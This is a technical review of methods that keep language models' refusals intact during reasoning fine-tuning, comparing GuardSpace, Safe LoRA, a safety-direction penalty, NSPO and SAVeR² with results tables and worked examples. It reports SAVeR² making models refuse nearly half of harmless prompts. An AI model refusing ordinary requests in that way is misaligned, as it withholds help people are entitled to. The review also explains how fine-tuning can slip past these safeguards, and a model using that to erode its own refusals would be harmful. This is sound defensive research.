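Zhang and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on GSM8K with GuardSpace had an average harmful score of 3.6% and an accuracy of 28.0%, compared with 14.4% and 26.0% with AsFT, an earlier defense. The difference in accuracy is only slightly larger than its standard error. Averaged over GSM8K and two text classification tasks, GuardSpace had a harmful score of 2.40% and an accuracy of 69.75%, compared with 8.13% and 67.87% for AsFT.

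The loss in accuracy depends on how much the activations of mathematics problems overlap with those of harmful prompts. They share many directions because both are English text. Suppose 90% of the squared length of a mathematics activation lies in directions that harmful prompts also use. The adapter then receives only the remaining 10%, which has about 0.32 of the original length, so it has to be about three times as strong to produce the same change in the output. A short fine-tuning run on easy problems can compensate for this, but training that has to change the model a great deal may not.

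Long chains of thought could also weaken the protection. GuardSpace protects the activations on harmful prompts, but a reasoning model then writes thousands of tokens, and self-jailbreaking happens in those tokens. If the activations on those tokens fall outside the protected directions, the adapter can still change how the model processes them.

### Do larger weight changes defeat these limits?

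These results don't test Xue and Mirzasoleiman's claim that limits like Safe LoRA's are often ineffective in reasoning training, which needs larger weight changes. GSM8K solutions are short, and Djuhera and colleagues' other tasks were questions about medicine and telecommunications. A direct test would be to fine-tune a chat model on long chains of thought with and without Safe LoRA, then measure accuracy and refusals.

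The method's arithmetic makes the claim plausible. If $C$ were an exact projection, a layer's update with a similarity of 0.8 would pass a threshold of 0.7, and the part outside the safety subspace would have 0.6 of the update's length, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. If reasoning training made the update ten times longer, the outside part would also be ten times longer, but the similarity would still be 0.8 and Safe LoRA would still not project it. Because the test depends only on direction, it can let through a change large enough to break refusals.

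A developer could raise $\tau$ so that Safe LoRA projects more layers, but that could reduce accuracy. Near the end of training, the loss rises roughly with the square of the size of the part removed, so removing a part ten times as large increases the loss by about a hundred times as much, as long as that approximation holds. No further training follows to repair the damage. Each altered layer also passes later layers activations that differ from the ones they were trained on.

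In one ablation, Djuhera and colleagues chose the layers to merge by Euclidean distance, which depends on an update's size as well as its direction, instead of by cosine similarity. GSM8K accuracy fell from 78.24% to 42.10% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 70.13% to 45.30% on Qwen2-7B. Both models ended up well below their accuracy before fine-tuning and were less safe than with the cosine test. This is the closest support for Xue and Mirzasoleiman's concern, but it comes from chat models and concerns merging layers rather than Safe LoRA's own replacement step.

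### A penalty along one safety direction

One experiment does protect refusals while chat models train on long chains of thought. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 solutions distilled from a DeepSeek model, averaging about 2,400 tokens each. It used rank-16 LoRA on every linear layer.

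Their method restricts activations instead of weights. Before training, they take 520 harmful requests and pair each with a refusal and with the start of a compliant answer. In each layer $\ell$, the average difference between the model's activations at the end of the two texts gives a safety direction $\hat S_\ell$ of length 1. During training, they measure how far fine-tuning has moved the activations $h_\ell$ along that direction and penalize the square:

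$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning}} + \frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} d_\ell^2, \qquad d_\ell = (h_\ell^{\text{tuned}} - h_\ell^{\text{original}})\cdot \hat S_\ell.$$

Here $M$ is the set of penalized layers and $\gamma$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty does not limit movement in any other direction, so it is much less restrictive than projecting onto a small subspace.

The only baselines were the original chat model and a model fine-tuned the same way without the penalty. The harmful score in the table comes from 300 requests, and GPQA is the 448-question version. AIME scores are averages of eight runs. All figures are percentages.

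| Model | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | SafetyBench accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, original | 29.7 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 69.1 | 10.0 |
| 3B, no penalty | 28.6 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 57.9 | 20.3 |
| 3B, penalty | 25.9 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 69.6 | 10.0 |
| 7B, original | 33.3 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 79.5 | 13.3 |
| 7B, no penalty | 35.7 | 10.8 | 7.5 | 76.5 | 25.3 |
| 7B, penalty | 31.3 | 15.0 | 9.6 | 79.4 | 11.3 |

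The penalty brought the harmful score back to about its original level in both models and restored scores on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. GPQA accuracy was 2.7 points lower in the smaller model and 4.4 points lower in the larger one than after training without the penalty. The average of the two losses is about 1.6 standard errors. Zhu and colleagues also tried five other penalty strengths on the 3B model, and all gave lower GPQA scores than no penalty. The penalty therefore probably reduces accuracy slightly on science questions, while the AIME results are mixed.

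The more serious problem is that the reasoning training hardly worked. Without the penalty, the 7B model gained 2.4 points on GPQA and the 3B model lost about one, while AIME scores changed by about one question. Training on the s1.1 data had raised a larger Qwen model's average accuracy by more than 22 points. Here there was little gain for the penalty to reduce, so this experiment provides little evidence of how much accuracy the penalty would remove in a successful run.

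The penalty restored the 7B model's safety mainly by making it answer harmful requests as a chat model would, without thinking first. Without the penalty, the model wrote a chain of thought on 60% of the harmful requests, and 39% of those responses were harmful. With the penalty, it wrote one on only 18%, and 42% of those were harmful. Its AIME scores can't show whether it also thinks less about mathematics, because the original model scores about the same without ever opening a thinking block.

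The 3B model produced reasoning for every harmful request. The judge counted 270 of its 300 responses as refusals, but 181 of those were repetitive loops. Of these loops, 56 contained some harmful content before breaking off. A model that loops on harmful requests might also loop on hard mathematics problems and reach the token limit.

Zhu and colleagues compute the penalty on reasoning examples alone. They argue that it carries over to harmful requests because the LoRA weights are the same for every input. But shared weights don't guarantee that, because an update's effect on a layer's output depends on the input. GuardSpace uses this dependence to make updates that change a layer's output on the task but not on harmful prompts. The penalty did carry over in the 7B model, where the average displacement on harmful requests went from −7.08 to 0.05 in the penalized layers.

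Choosing which layers to penalize was harder. Zhu and colleagues first penalized seven layers of the 3B model. This nearly eliminated displacement in those layers, but the harmful score fell only from 20.3 to 18.7 because later layers still moved. They had to penalize 14 layers. In the 7B model, five layers were enough, and penalizing four more raised the harmful score from 11.3 to 19.3, as the next layer moved further. Training can therefore get around a restriction by changing other parts of the model, which is a reason to expect limits on only part of it to fail in long runs.

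The loss of accuracy may also depend on the layer. Zhu and colleagues extracted a reasoning direction from correct and incorrect solutions and compared it with the safety direction, after rescaling the activations to keep a few dominant dimensions from distorting the result. In the layers they first chose to penalize, the average cosine similarity was about −0.13, so most of what improves reasoning lies outside the safety direction. In the last three layers of the 7B model, it was about −0.7, so holding those layers in place could reduce accuracy much more.

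The same training didn't weaken refusals in every model. Two runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model left it as safe as before. Ministral 3 3B didn't become less safe either, but its GPQA accuracy fell from 41.52% to 18.97% without any defense. An experimenter testing a defense without that undefended run could easily have blamed the defense for the drop.

### NSPO and the null space of general tasks

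In realignment, the developer wants to preserve the model's reasoning, so the projection restricts the safety update instead. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NSPO, a method of this kind for reinforcement learning. It uses the same null-space idea as GuardSpace, but with ordinary tasks in place of harmful prompts.

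The method runs 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the original model and records the inputs to each weight matrix as the columns of a matrix $K$. It then requires every safety update $\Delta$ to satisfy

$$\Delta K = 0, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad (W+\Delta)K = WK.$$

NSPO keeps the layer's outputs on the recorded examples exactly the same. It finds the eigenvectors of $KK^\top$ whose eigenvalues are zero, collects them in a matrix $\hat U$, and multiplies each safety gradient by $\hat U \hat U^\top$.

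In practice, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. Activations in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model have 3,584 dimensions, and a thousand examples contain far more tokens than that, so their activations can easily span every dimension. Niu and colleagues therefore treat eigenvalues below $5 \times 10^{-4}$ as zero, which makes the constraint approximate. Raising the cutoff let the safety update use more directions and made the models safer but less capable.

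NSPO was tested on two chat models. The table compares it with W-DOOR, an earlier method that trains on safety and general data together. OlympiadBench contains problems from science and mathematics olympiads, and HarmBench is a set of harmful requests. All figures are percentages.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | LiveCodeBench | Harmful score, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 75.44 | 27.55 | 5.70 | 13.37 | 7.50 |
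| + NSPO | 76.42 | 27.10 | 5.00 | 13.43 | 0.18 |
| + W-DOOR | 71.11 | 20.11 | 5.25 | 12.68 | 2.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 81.65 | 74.80 | 37.80 | 24.07 | 13.83 |
| + NSPO | 81.96 | 75.05 | 39.00 | 24.05 | 0.50 |
| + W-DOOR | 57.85 | 37.15 | 15.15 | 22.23 | 0.51 |

NSPO lowered no mathematics or coding score by more than 0.7 points. On the Qwen model, W-DOOR reached almost the same harmful score as NSPO but lost 37.65 points on MATH. The projection seems to explain much of NSPO's result. When Niu and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning without the projection, the models became safe but lost considerable ability. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model preserved ability but left the models less safe.

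Neither model writes long chains of thought, so the result may not carry over to reasoning models. Their developers would have to record activations from solutions with thousands of tokens each. More varied activations leave fewer unused directions for the safety update to fit into. Niu and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they increased the sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, which improved general ability but reduced safety.

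### SAVeR² and its accuracy results

Sun and colleagues tested projection on finished reasoning models. At each training step, SAVeR² removes the part of the safety gradient $g_s$ that opposes the reasoning gradient $g_r$. When the two conflict, it replaces $g_s$ with

$$\tilde g_s = g_s + c\,g_r, \qquad c = \frac{|\langle g_s, g_r\rangle|}{\|g_r\|^2}.$$

This is the smallest change to $g_s$ that removes the conflict. It blocks one direction at a time, whereas NSPO blocks every direction that the recorded activations use.

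The table gives accuracy before and after safety training for three DeepSeek distilled Qwen models. The last row is the average score on several safety tests, where a higher score is safer.

| Test | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.00 → 33.33 | 56.67 → 56.67 | 66.67 → 70.00 |
| MATH500 | 79.80 → 77.80 | 92.80 → 93.06 | 94.00 → 93.20 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.25 → 13.86 | 39.76 → 33.73 | 50.00 → 51.20 |
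| HumanEval | 65.24 → 71.95 | 89.63 → 90.24 | 88.41 → 90.24 |
| MMLU | 41.41 → 40.02 | 48.62 → 50.41 | 67.65 → 64.55 |
| Average accuracy | 45.94 → 47.39 | 65.50 → 64.82 | 73.35 → 73.84 |
| Average safety | 30.98 → 82.66 | 44.03 → 92.80 | 65.80 → 94.28 |

Average accuracy barely changed, while all three models became much safer, but the 7B model lost six points on LiveCodeBench. The percentages suggest a test of 166 problems, so the loss would be ten problems, only slightly more than one standard error. Every other safety method in the comparison also lowered this score, so the starting score may have been high by chance, or coding may be easier to damage than mathematics.

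The projection's contribution is less clear. When Sun and colleagues removed it from the 7B run, accuracy fell from 93.06% to 90.60% on MATH500 and from 33.73% to 32.53% on LiveCodeBench. Both differences are within about 1.5 standard errors. SAVeR² also mixes in reasoning data and learns from the model's own responses, and those choices may account for most of the preserved accuracy.

Although SAVeR² protected reasoning, it made the model refuse more harmless prompts. The accuracy figures seem to come from the version trained without harmless requests, since the safety scores match. That version refused an average of 47.67% of harmless prompts across three test sets, compared with 4.67% before safety training. Adding harmless requests to the training data lowered the rate to 22.33%.

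### A two-dimensional example

Sun and colleagues prove something weaker than their claim that their projection eliminates the safety tax, as a model with two weights shows. Let the weights be $a = 1$ and $b = 1$. Suppose the loss on mathematics is $a^2$ and the loss on code is $b^2$, so both start at 1. The average reasoning loss is $\frac12(a^2+b^2) = 1$, and its gradient is $g_r = (1, 1)$. Let the safety gradient be $g_s = (2, -3)$.

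The inner product is $2 - 3 = -1$, so the gradients conflict. Since $\|g_r\|^2 = 2$, the corrected safety gradient is

$$\tilde g_s = (2,-3) + \tfrac12(1,1) = (2.5, -2.5),$$

which is perpendicular to $g_r$. With a learning rate of 0.1, a safety step without the correction moves the weights to $(0.8, 1.3)$ and raises the average loss to 1.165. A step with the correction moves them to $(0.75, 1.25)$ and raises it to 1.0625. The projection has removed more than half of the damage at almost no cost to safety. (SAVeR² also takes a reasoning step at the same time, which could offset the rest, but the example leaves that out.)

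The remaining rise of 0.0625 comes from curvature. The corrected step starts along a line of constant reasoning loss, but the step is straight and the line curves. The guarantee is first-order, so it holds only for vanishingly small steps. Ten steps of a tenth the size would raise the loss by only about 0.006 in total. But if safety training kept pushing equally hard for 100 full-sized steps, the average loss would rise from 1 to 7.25, even with every step corrected.

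Sun and colleagues' own bound allows for this. It limits the total loss of reasoning performance to

$$\frac{L}{2}\sum_t \eta_t^2 \,\|\tilde g_s^t + \beta g_r^t\|^2,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $\beta$ weights the reasoning gradient and $L$ measures how sharply the reasoning objective curves. Small learning rates keep the sum small, but $L$ is unknown for a real model. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent. Common optimizers such as AdamW rescale each weight's gradient separately, and after rescaling, the step may oppose $g_r$ again. NSPO's constraint has the same weakness, although with plain gradient descent and exactly zero eigenvalues it would hold for steps of any size.

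### Reasoning samples that miss what matters

After the corrected step in the example, the loss on mathematics has fallen from 1 to 0.5625, but the loss on code has risen to 1.5625, because the projection protects only the average of the two. A real model could lose coding ability in the same way while its mathematics scores held steady. The 7B model's scores fit this pattern, although its drop in coding may be due to chance.

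SAVeR² makes this more likely by how it selects reasoning samples. A projection that removes much of the safety gradient slows safety training, so Sun and colleagues keep only the reasoning samples that conflict least with that gradient. In the example, only code conflicts with $g_s$. If the method keeps one of the two samples, it drops code, so there is no conflict to remove and it applies the safety gradient unchanged. The loss on code then rises to 1.69, as it would with no projection. The theoretical bound covers the gradient of the whole reasoning objective, so it no longer applies once the method has discarded the samples most at risk.

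When the model always solves a problem, every answer earns the same reward, so under GRPO the problem contributes nothing to $g_r$. SAVeR² leaves out the easiest problems for this reason. The projection therefore doesn't account for how a safety update would affect them.

NSPO records activations on solved and unsolved problems alike, so it doesn't depend on rewards in this way, but it still depends on the choice of examples. Models kept less general ability when Niu and colleagues built the projection from common-sense questions, code or mathematics alone than when they combined all three. For a reasoning model, the examples would also have to cover long solutions, including the places where the model identifies a mistake and starts again.

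RPSA freezes the weights that are critical for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. This is simpler than recomputing a projection at every step, but the developer has to identify the critical weights correctly, and changes elsewhere in the network can still alter the inputs that the frozen weights receive.
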